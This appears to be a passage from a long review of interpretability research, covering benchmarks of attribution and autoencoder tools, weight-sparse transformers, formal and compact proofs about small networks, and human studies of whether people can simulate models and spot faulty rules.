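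Whether the rule used a field explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of the variation in plain gradients' scores, but only about 2% in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended more on which field was being scored, which explained 47% of their variation. In one of the autoencoder methods, the feature descriptions mentioned the car's condition about 110 times on average when the rule ignored condition and 123 times when the rule used it. They never mentioned colour, even when colour decided the label. An analyst who relied on the number of mentions would conclude that almost any model used condition.

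These scores don't depend on GPT-5.1's skill, so they make the diagnosis more convincing than the accuracy figures alone would. A human expert might still get more out of the same material, though the circuit traces would be tedious to read. Zhong and colleagues had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because researchers had trained them on the original Gemma model, so their dictionaries may have lacked features for the planted rules, much as the list of jet quantities lacked ratios. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the fine-tuned models closer to the original by mixing general text into the training, but the autoencoders did no better. The team also let an AI coding agent try 78 variants of the procedure over about 25 hours. The agent improved on RelP by one or two points but found no new source of information.

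The benchmark covers one small model, shallow rules and ten random queries, and the analyst can't choose which cars to ask about. Each field also corresponds to a few definite words in the input, which favors gradient-based methods. In a personal recap, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, one of the researchers trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, because a tool that fails in such a clean setting is unlikely to do well in a messy one, but a tool that succeeds there may still fail elsewhere.

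### The same gap in ordinary behaviour

Planted rules may differ from those a network learns by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore collected odd behaviours from language models and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names were evidently the cause.

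Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI models the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in plain language. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, with any of the three families of predictor.

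As in Pando, the tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one of the plain-language tools, only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour produced an explicit statement that the feature caused it. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, so their result is not evidence about the method that worked best in Pando.

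Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports on its models, often where nobody can run a clean experiment. Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, still consider the tools valuable in these cases because they give evidence about internal states that no other method provides. But they advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. The experiment is easy for a pump monitor, since an engineer can change one reading and see whether the label changes.

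### Networks trained to be readable

In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this by setting all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

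The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small classification tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

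1. In the first layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model closes with a double mark, otherwise with a single one.

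The circuit can do the task on its own, and the network fails at the task without it. Anyone who knows Python can also see that the rule is right.

The circuit for closing lists was more useful for validation because its rule is wrong. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets, and a simple list needs one. The network estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten symbols, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a simple list has 0.1, so the network gets both right. After 40 symbols, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the network wrongly closes it with one bracket.

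Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete network. They also made the network close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. The long-list error also occurred in ordinary networks of similar ability. The recovered rule helped people find inputs where the classifier fails, which a test set of short lists would not have revealed.

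The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the "kind of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer as expected, but this work is preliminary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

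Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, roughly estimated how much is readable. They switched off one weight at a time, noted where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places, such as "near verbs of speaking". For a description to pass, restoring the weight only in those places had to recover at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The description also had to hold up on new text.

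By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable. In another sparse model the share was about 10%, while in two ordinary networks it was 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. Even a description that meets the standard covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

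### Proving that a circuit matches the network

Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it can have the same weakness as the 99% pump summary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a formal verifier to check that the circuit C stays close to the full network G throughout a region Z:

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. In their tests on image networks, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after arbitrarily small changes to the input.

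Finding the smallest circuit is also harder than finding a minimal sufficient reason, which can always be done by removing features one at a time. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. Suppose one component copies input b and two others copy input a. The network always outputs b, because the two copies of a cancel out. Removing any one component means the output no longer always matches b, so a search that removes one component at a time stops with all three. But removing both copies of a leaves a single component that still always outputs b.

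### From a mechanism to a guarantee of accuracy

A correct account of how a network works should make it easier to prove that the network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million.

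The networks use attention to give each number a weight, then copy the numbers in proportion to their weights. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average. With the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the largest number gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or 53% of the total weight. With 50, 40, 40, 40, it gets nearly all of the weight.

The simplest way to prove accuracy is to run the network on every input. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 10, 30, 50, 20, it is enough to check simpler sequences, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. These keep the largest number and the last one and fill the other places with at most one further value. Even shorter proofs rely on the full account of the mechanism and assume the worst case for whatever that account leaves out.

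| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without accounting for how certain parts vary together | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks' actual accuracy is the same throughout, about 99.9%. The shorter proofs just guarantee less of it.

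The last two rows differ because assuming the worst about each part separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but bounding the parts separately gives a worst case of −10, because the first might add 0 while the second subtracts 10. Avoiding this requires knowing that both parts depend on the same y.

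Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a mechanism produced by any method. But small errors without a recognisable pattern remain a serious obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each weight matrix behind the attention step, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

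The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, now aims for accurate estimates instead of worst-case guarantees. In 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One network with ten weights reads two numbers and returns the position of the smaller. Its ReLU units divide the input plane into six wedges, and in each wedge the label depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are both positive. The correct boundary is the line x₀ = x₁.

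In four of the wedges, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's boundary slightly. The network is wrong only in the slivers between its boundary and the correct one, which make up about 1 / (2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one input in 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate. So ARC recovered the network's rule and found that it fails only on inputs whose two numbers are almost equal.

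The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Another has 432 and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do and used what it learned to build a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99%. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those in the hand-built one, so it does not know whether the trained network follows the same rule. In an August talk on these networks, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of weights as potentially "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

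## Whether people can work out a model's labels

Researchers who analyze trained networks weight by weight are specialists. Other researchers have tested people without special training, mostly on models small enough to fit on a page or two, and many people still make mistakes.

### Predicting a label and predicting a change

Researchers can measure simulatability, the ability to work through a model by hand, by asking people questions with known answers. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and predicts the model's label. In counterfactual simulation, she predicts what happens to the label when the input changes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* traces this distinction to 2020 work by Hase and Bansal. For the pump tree, a forward question is which label the monitor gives at T = 70, V = 5 and P = 3. The answer is "normal". A counterfactual question is whether that label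 changes if the pressure rises to 7. It does, to "fault".

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct, and also to argue about how much a small change in the client's details would have altered it. They call a model locally interpretable only if people can do both.

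The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who had passed an addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used artificial data with two to five features named a, b, c and so on, so subject knowledge could not help. People saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each product and sum. According to the text, the networks had one hidden layer of three ReLU units, but the worksheet printed in the paper has two such layers.

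After the forward question, one feature changed slightly and people had to give the resulting label. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Half the changes flipped the label, and guessing would score 50% on either question.

| Model | First label correct | Label after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
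| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did better than guessing on every task except predicting the network's label after a change. Their 54% accuracy on that task would count as slightly better than chance if it were the only test, but not after Slack and colleagues correct for the 28 tests they ran.

A group can also beat chance when most of its members are guessing. If we assume that each person either worked out the first label or guessed, about 54% worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the network. Slack and colleagues conclude that people can simulate all three types of model, but on this estimate most people could not simulate the logistic regression or the network, even with every step of the arithmetic laid out.

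Computing a network's label didn't teach people much about the network. Of the 556 people who got its first label right, only 61% also got the second one right, compared with 83% for the tree. The printed worksheet, in which *a* falls from −85 to −89, shows what they would have had to notice. At −85, all three units in the second layer output zero, so the final score is the constant −4.78 and the label is "no". Lowering *a* raises two outputs of the first layer, but no unit in the second layer gives either of them a positive weight, so the second layer stays at zero and the label can't change. Someone who sees this can answer in seconds instead of redoing the calculation.

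People spent much less time on the second question than on the first. Slack and colleagues infer that people were reasoning about the change instead of recalculating everything. For the networks, people may have been guessing.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict people's performance from the model alone. They counted the operations a computer performs to label one input. Each test in a tree takes three operations: fetching the feature's value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. The leaf at the end adds two more, so a path with d tests takes 3d + 2 operations. A path with five tests takes 17, and one with ten takes 32. The pump tree takes 8 or 11, depending on whether the reading goes through two tests or three.

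People took longer as this count rose for all three types of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The counts for logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of the count from the effect of the model type. Some people may also have misunderstood the worksheets, which would hide any trend.

Some runs with the networks took more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues suspect that people kept going because they feared losing their payment, and conclude that nobody could simulate such a network under time pressure. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit near 100 operations. This limit is tentative because the experiment had no trees or logistic regressions of that size, so people may have failed because the models were networks, not because of the number of operations.

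The count also covers only one event at a time, so it is just 62 even for the first section's tree of depth 20, which has a million leaves. Neither of the two questions tests whether people can work out the rule for a whole region.

### What makes a rule slow to work through

Counting operations treats them all as equally hard, which they are not. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked 334 people about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for the output at given values, and others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it ever becomes negative. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's average confidence and fitted the result, as a percentage, with

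score = 79.1 − 0.2L − 0.5n − 3.4f − 4.5c

Here L is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and n is the number of operations. f is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, and c is the number of times one of these directly contains another. Adding a constant to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the whole formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or 8.6 if the outermost operation is already a cosine. The fit explains only about half of the variation in the scores, but it suggests that a long weighted sum can be easier to follow than a short formula with nested functions.

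Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied rules written as conditions in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varying several kinds of complexity separately. Participants used lists of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, about whom they had no prior knowledge. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited. Most of the others were excluded because they failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules.

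New concepts, which are combinations of conditions that the rules use repeatedly, slowed people down most, adding about six seconds each. An extra line added only about one second. Repeating the same condition in several lines had no clear effect, although designers of rule-learning algorithms often try to avoid this. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should focus more on length and new concepts.

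Surprisingly, people were slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. In the pump's case, an engineer would read "fault if T > 80, or if V > 4 and P > 6" faster than "fault if T > 80 or the pump is strained", with a second line defining "strained". This may be because separate definitions make the list harder to scan. However, the aliens' concepts were all new to the participants, and Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiar ones would also slow people down. For example, an engineer who has dealt with cavitation for years doesn't need to look up its definition.

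None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. The type of question mattered more. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward ones, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong.

### Rules or weights

In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did better with trees than with weighted sums. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) found that the better format depends on the data, the task and whether people have to remember the explanation. The researchers trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. Participants saw a surrogate of the network: a tree with two or three levels, a table of weights, or a random alternation of the two. The surrogates agreed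 with the network on 90% of the cases in the experiment.

The 340 participants first predicted the network's label for 40 cases, with the surrogate visible for some cases and hidden for others. They saw the right answer after each case. In another 40 cases, they had to change one feature to flip the network's label. About 300 other people failed the comprehension questions at the start and did not take part.

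With the tree in view, people predicted 79% of the mushroom labels and 75% of the wine labels correctly. Following the tree without mistakes would have given 90%. When they had to remember the tree, accuracy fell to 64% on both datasets, but hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy. As a result, people working from memory did better on wine with the weights (72%) than with the tree (64%). When the surrogate was visible, people did better on mushrooms with the tree (79%) than with the weights (66%).

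Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the data explain part of this. The wine features affect quality in a roughly linear way, which suits a weighted sum, while the mushroom data are less linear and the tree for those data was slightly smaller. The surrogates' complexity had no significant effect, but their complexity varied little. Slack and colleagues count 8 operations for a path through two levels of a tree and 11 for a path through three.

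Flipping the label was much harder. On wine, people succeeded in 44% of cases with weights and 27% with rules, while on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. Some of these failures probably occurred because the surrogate tree did not match the network exactly. Someone who moves the alcohol content just past the tree's threshold has understood the tree, but the network's boundary may lie further on.

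### Simulating the person

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of how a person uses each format. They began by asking 24 students to think aloud. With weights, some students did rough multiplication and addition, while others remembered which way each feature pushed the label and checked whether its value was high or low. With trees, students followed the branches. To flip a label, students worked backwards from the weights, moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated the change they had made last time.

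The first part of CoXAM is memory. Each remembered fact has an activation of

ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each use. CoXAM adds random noise, subtracts a penalty if the fact doesn't match what the person is looking for, and recalls the fact only if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is −1. Leaving aside noise and penalties, a fact used 10 and 40 seconds ago has an activation of −0.75, so CoXAM recalls it. A fact used only once, 40 seconds ago, has an activation of −1.84 and is lost.

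This helps explain why trees are hard to remember. A person following a tree from memory has to recall a feature, its threshold and the next branch at every level, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. People also use the tests deep in the tree less often. With the pump tree, she would use the test V > 4 on every reading but the pressure test only for cool pumps that vibrate strongly. According to CoXAM, she would tend to forget the pressure threshold first, which she needs for the region where cavitation is a risk.

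The second part estimates how clear a case is. For weights, the evidence E is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of all contributions. In the linear pump monitor, a reading of T = 70 and V = 5 gives contributions of 4.2 and 2.5, and the constant contributes −6. The total is 0.7 and the sizes add up to 12.7, so E is about 0.06. For T = 110 and V = 8, E is about 0.28. The probability that a person answers in line with the evidence is 1/(1 + e^(−kE)), where k increases with effort and decreases with mental noise. If k is 10, this probability is 63% for the first reading and 94% for the second. People should therefore make most of their mistakes near the decision boundary.

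The third part chooses a strategy by comparing

value = chance of a correct answer − γ × time

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. Through trial and error, CoXAM learns which strategies have the highest value. When both formats were available for the wine data, it preferred to follow the tree, although relying on the direction of the weights was slightly more accurate, because the tree took an estimated 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1.

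CoXAM also suggests that how much a table of weights helps depends on how people use it. On wine, relying on the features' directions gave 73% accuracy in the simulation and rough arithmetic gave 48%. On mushrooms, arithmetic did better, with 63% accuracy compared with 53% for directions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest teaching people the strategy that works for the data.

Across 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, CoXAM's accuracy on the forward task correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. On the flipping task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. But the researchers had tuned CoXAM's settings for memory, noise and impatience to each participant's answers on the same forward cases, so the close match shows that CoXAM can reproduce the results, which is easier than predicting how new people will handle a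 new model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing them in studies with real users.

### When the explanation only points to a place

A decision tree or a table of weights is a complete rule, but many common explanations only highlight the parts of an input that mattered, so people have to infer the rule themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such highlights need to be.

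Baer and colleagues showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wiggly curves, each 200 time points long. Every curve contained an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) that lasted 30 points. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the important one was hard to find without help. Coloured highlights marked the region the AI supposedly used, but not which feature of it mattered. The researchers used no real AI, so they knew the true rule and could control exactly how wrong the highlights were. For one group, the highlighted region matched the peak or valley completely, apart from some visual noise. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the region so that it overlapped the peak or valley by 85%, 70% or 55%.

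Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap | People | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

At 70% overlap, the highlights still covered 21 of the 30 important points, but accuracy was clearly lower than at 85% or 100%. Reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference, since accuracy had little room left to fall. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% than at 100%, but this comparison was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues suspect a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%.

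The averages don't describe individuals well. With perfect highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others scored near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlights thus reduced the number of people who could do the task at all. Baer and colleagues don't know why so many people failed with perfect highlights. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas and not the curve underneath, so they may not have understood how to use the highlights.

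People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100%. Their ratings were related to their accuracy only when the highlights were perfect.

Every group saw some highlights, so the experiment can't show whether the 70% version misled people or just didn't help them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models, people make predictions both before and after seeing an explanation. A similar comparison here would show whether the highlights helped or hurt.

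### Right predictions from a wrong rule

Of the 23 people who did well with perfect highlights, only 12 described the right rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the rule but been unable to explain it, since shapes in a curve are hard to put into words. Others may have learned a shortcut that happened to work.

A larger experiment found clear cases of such shortcuts. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social media feed of political posts, ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Nobody told them how the ranking worked. After some practice with feedback, they had to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

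Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the ranking used a single concept, the concept came readily to mind, and people and the algorithm applied it in the same way. People averaged 85% on the five rankings that met all three conditions and 54%, barely better than guessing, on the other 20.

People could predict a ranking by severe toxicity, which came from a deep neural network, because they already knew what a toxic post looks like. They did badly when the algorithm simply counted first-person pronouns, because hardly anyone thought of that. So the ranking that took more computation was easier to predict. The number of operations may still be a good guide to how long someone needs to work through a rule on paper, but in this experiment people had to find the rule from its results.

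People whose description completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched weakly or not at all. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted pronouns predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old.

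These shortcuts worked because of coincidences in the posts. For the algorithm that ranked by likes, ranking by replies would have given the same order for every pair that Popowski and colleagues compared. A participant who believed that replies decided the order could therefore get a perfect score, and her mistake would show only on a pair in which one post had more likes and the other more replies. The pairs also combined posts from near the top and near the bottom of the ranking, so few pairs were close.

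## Whether people can tell a correct rule from a faulty one

An engineer who can work out the pump monitor's label for any reading still has to decide whether the rule behind the labels is right. To follow a rule, she computes κ(x) for one event x. To validate it in a region R, she has to decide whether

κ(x) is acceptable for every x in R

and R includes events that nobody has shown her. A single bad event refutes this claim, but a hundred good ones leave it open. She could label a hundred ordinary readings correctly with the pump tree and never come across the cavitating pump that it labels normal.

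### A small rule with a gap

Suppose a robot starts at square (0, 0) of a grid and moves one square per step, up, down, left or right. It wins if it reaches a flag at (6, 0) within ten steps, but loses if it ever comes within one square of a guard who stands still at (3, 0). Its designers give it a rule with two conditions:

- at some step from 0 to 10, be at the flag
- at every step from 0 to 5, be more than one square from the guard

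This rule is a classifier that labels each whole path "allowed" or "forbidden". The robot may take any allowed path, so the rule is valid only if every allowed path wins.

A reader will probably try a sensible path first, in which the robot goes up two squares, across six and down two. It reaches the flag at step 10 without coming near the guard, so this path obeys the rule and wins. The rule also allows a losing path, which a reader who stops here would miss. If the robot goes up two squares, across three and down one, it is at (3, 1) at step 6, right next to the guard, and it loses. The path still obeys both conditions if it continues across three squares and down one, because it reaches the flag at step 10 and the second condition expired after step 5.

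The reader followed the rule correctly, but she looked for a winning path, and only a losing path could have shown that the rule was faulty. The gap is easy to miss because it is something the rule leaves out, and because no sensible person would walk up to the guard. A planning program might do so if it only has to satisfy the rule. Changing the 5 to a 10 closes the gap.

### Sixty-two people and sixty rules

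Researchers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, where F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". The robot's rule becomes

F[0,10](at flag) ∧ G[0,5](distance to guard > 1)

Many papers describe rules of this kind as interpretable because each symbol has an exact meaning that translates into English. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could use such rules for validation.

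Sixty-two adults took part in the study, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. Each case consisted of a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team, which had to bring a flag home while avoiding red players who never moved. The rule was shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants could answer that the rule guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that blue could satisfy it and still lose. They earned money for each correct answer.

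On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would have given 33%. But half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

People approved most of the valid rules, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people stopped once they had found one winning plan, as the reader of the robot's rule did. Wrongly approving a rule is a worse error than wrongly rejecting one here, because validation is meant to catch faulty rules.

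The format made no significant difference, although people said they preferred the English text. Complexity, measured by the number of symbols and the depth of nesting, also made no significant difference, but even the longest rule had only 49 symbols. People were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations). Those familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether or not they were right.

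Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable, and checked how they supported that claim. Three cited relevant evidence from social science, but none built that evidence into its method, and none tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### Is temporal logic a fair test?

Temporal logic has difficulties that the pump tree lacks. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers misread a related language, linear temporal logic. The study began after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

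People often misread "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until someone resets it" means that someone eventually resets it. In one round of the study, about half of the 57 students thought the statement could also be true if the second event never happened. People can also overlook a missing "always". The formula "P < 6" by itself covers only the first moment, so an engineer who takes it to cover every moment could approve a monitor that checks the pressure only once.

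Two groups of students translated formulas into English and got 23% and 24% of their answers wrong, while 29 researchers who already knew the logic got 15% wrong. Translating English into formulas was much harder. Both groups of students got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong.

So some of the failures in Siu and colleagues' experiment may be due to the language. Misread symbols can't explain all of them, because people did no better with the English text, which contained no symbols. Still, the 45% figure probably doesn't apply to something like the pump tree, because an engineer can check its five leaves one by one, whereas the robot's rule gives her no such list. But each leaf covers a great many readings, and she still has to think of the cavitating pump herself.

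Expertise is a more serious limitation. The study had only thirteen participants, and Siu and colleagues point out that formal methods experts rarely check rules by hand. The game was also new to everyone, so nobody could draw on years of experience with how such robots fail, as an engineer can with pumps. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in finding ways around rules, which auditors and some lawyers have, might be more useful than practice in writing them.

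### Does practice with examples help?

People may also have had too little training, so in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had them work through examples. The 55 participants judged ten rules for a game much like the robot's as either valid or invalid. The rules used F and G but not "until", so misreading "until" played no part.

A control group only had to say whether a rule was valid. To call a rule valid, the other participants first had to draw three paths that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, they first had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the rule. The results exclude eight people who gave up.

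| Group | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and had no clear effect on their judgement. Hurley and colleagues tested only one session and note that much of the evidence for this style of learning comes from courses lasting a semester or more.

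People were about as accurate on faulty rules as on valid ones, so the tendency to accept faulty rules did not reappear. That tendency may depend on details such as the number of possible answers. The paths people drew still suggest that following a rule and judging it are separate skills. When a rule was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected it. They understood what the rule allowed but did not find a path that obeyed it and still lost. When a rule was valid, people who judged it correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. The design partly guarantees this result, because anyone who calls a valid rule invalid has to draw a path that obeys it and loses, and no such path exists.

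Three winning paths are also weak evidence that a rule is correct, as the robot's rule shows. One participant used a more promising method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still run out of time. With the robot's rule, this method leads straight to the square next to the guard. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such edge cases and show them to people.

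*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does not require people to work with formulas. A person labels example sequences and answers questions in plain language, and a program learns the rule from her responses. Anyone who saw the path past the guard would label it "forbidden", so the difficulty is in choosing which examples to show her.

### When the mistake is on the screen

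In these experiments, people had to find the bad event themselves. Noticing a mistake should be easier when they can see the event alongside the model's workings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using models that predict the prices of New York flats. The task is similar, except that these models predict a number instead of a label.

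The simplest model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second model used six more features and gave the same rounded prices for almost every flat in the experiment. Some people saw a model's weights and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same flats, described by all eight features. For each flat, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

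People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

To see whether people would correct a mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up a flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model prices it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 is for the bathrooms. People who were shown the model's weights could see both the odd layout and the weight that made the price too high, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who weren't. The gap was small, about $37,000 based on the reported analysis of variance.

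A real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Here too, people who saw a model's weights made worse estimates than people who saw only its predictions. People who had no model did better than both groups.

Three more experiments, for a total of 3,800 people, varied the set-up. The table shows what happened with the three-bathroom flat.

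| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of showing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 in all | no warning | smaller corrections |
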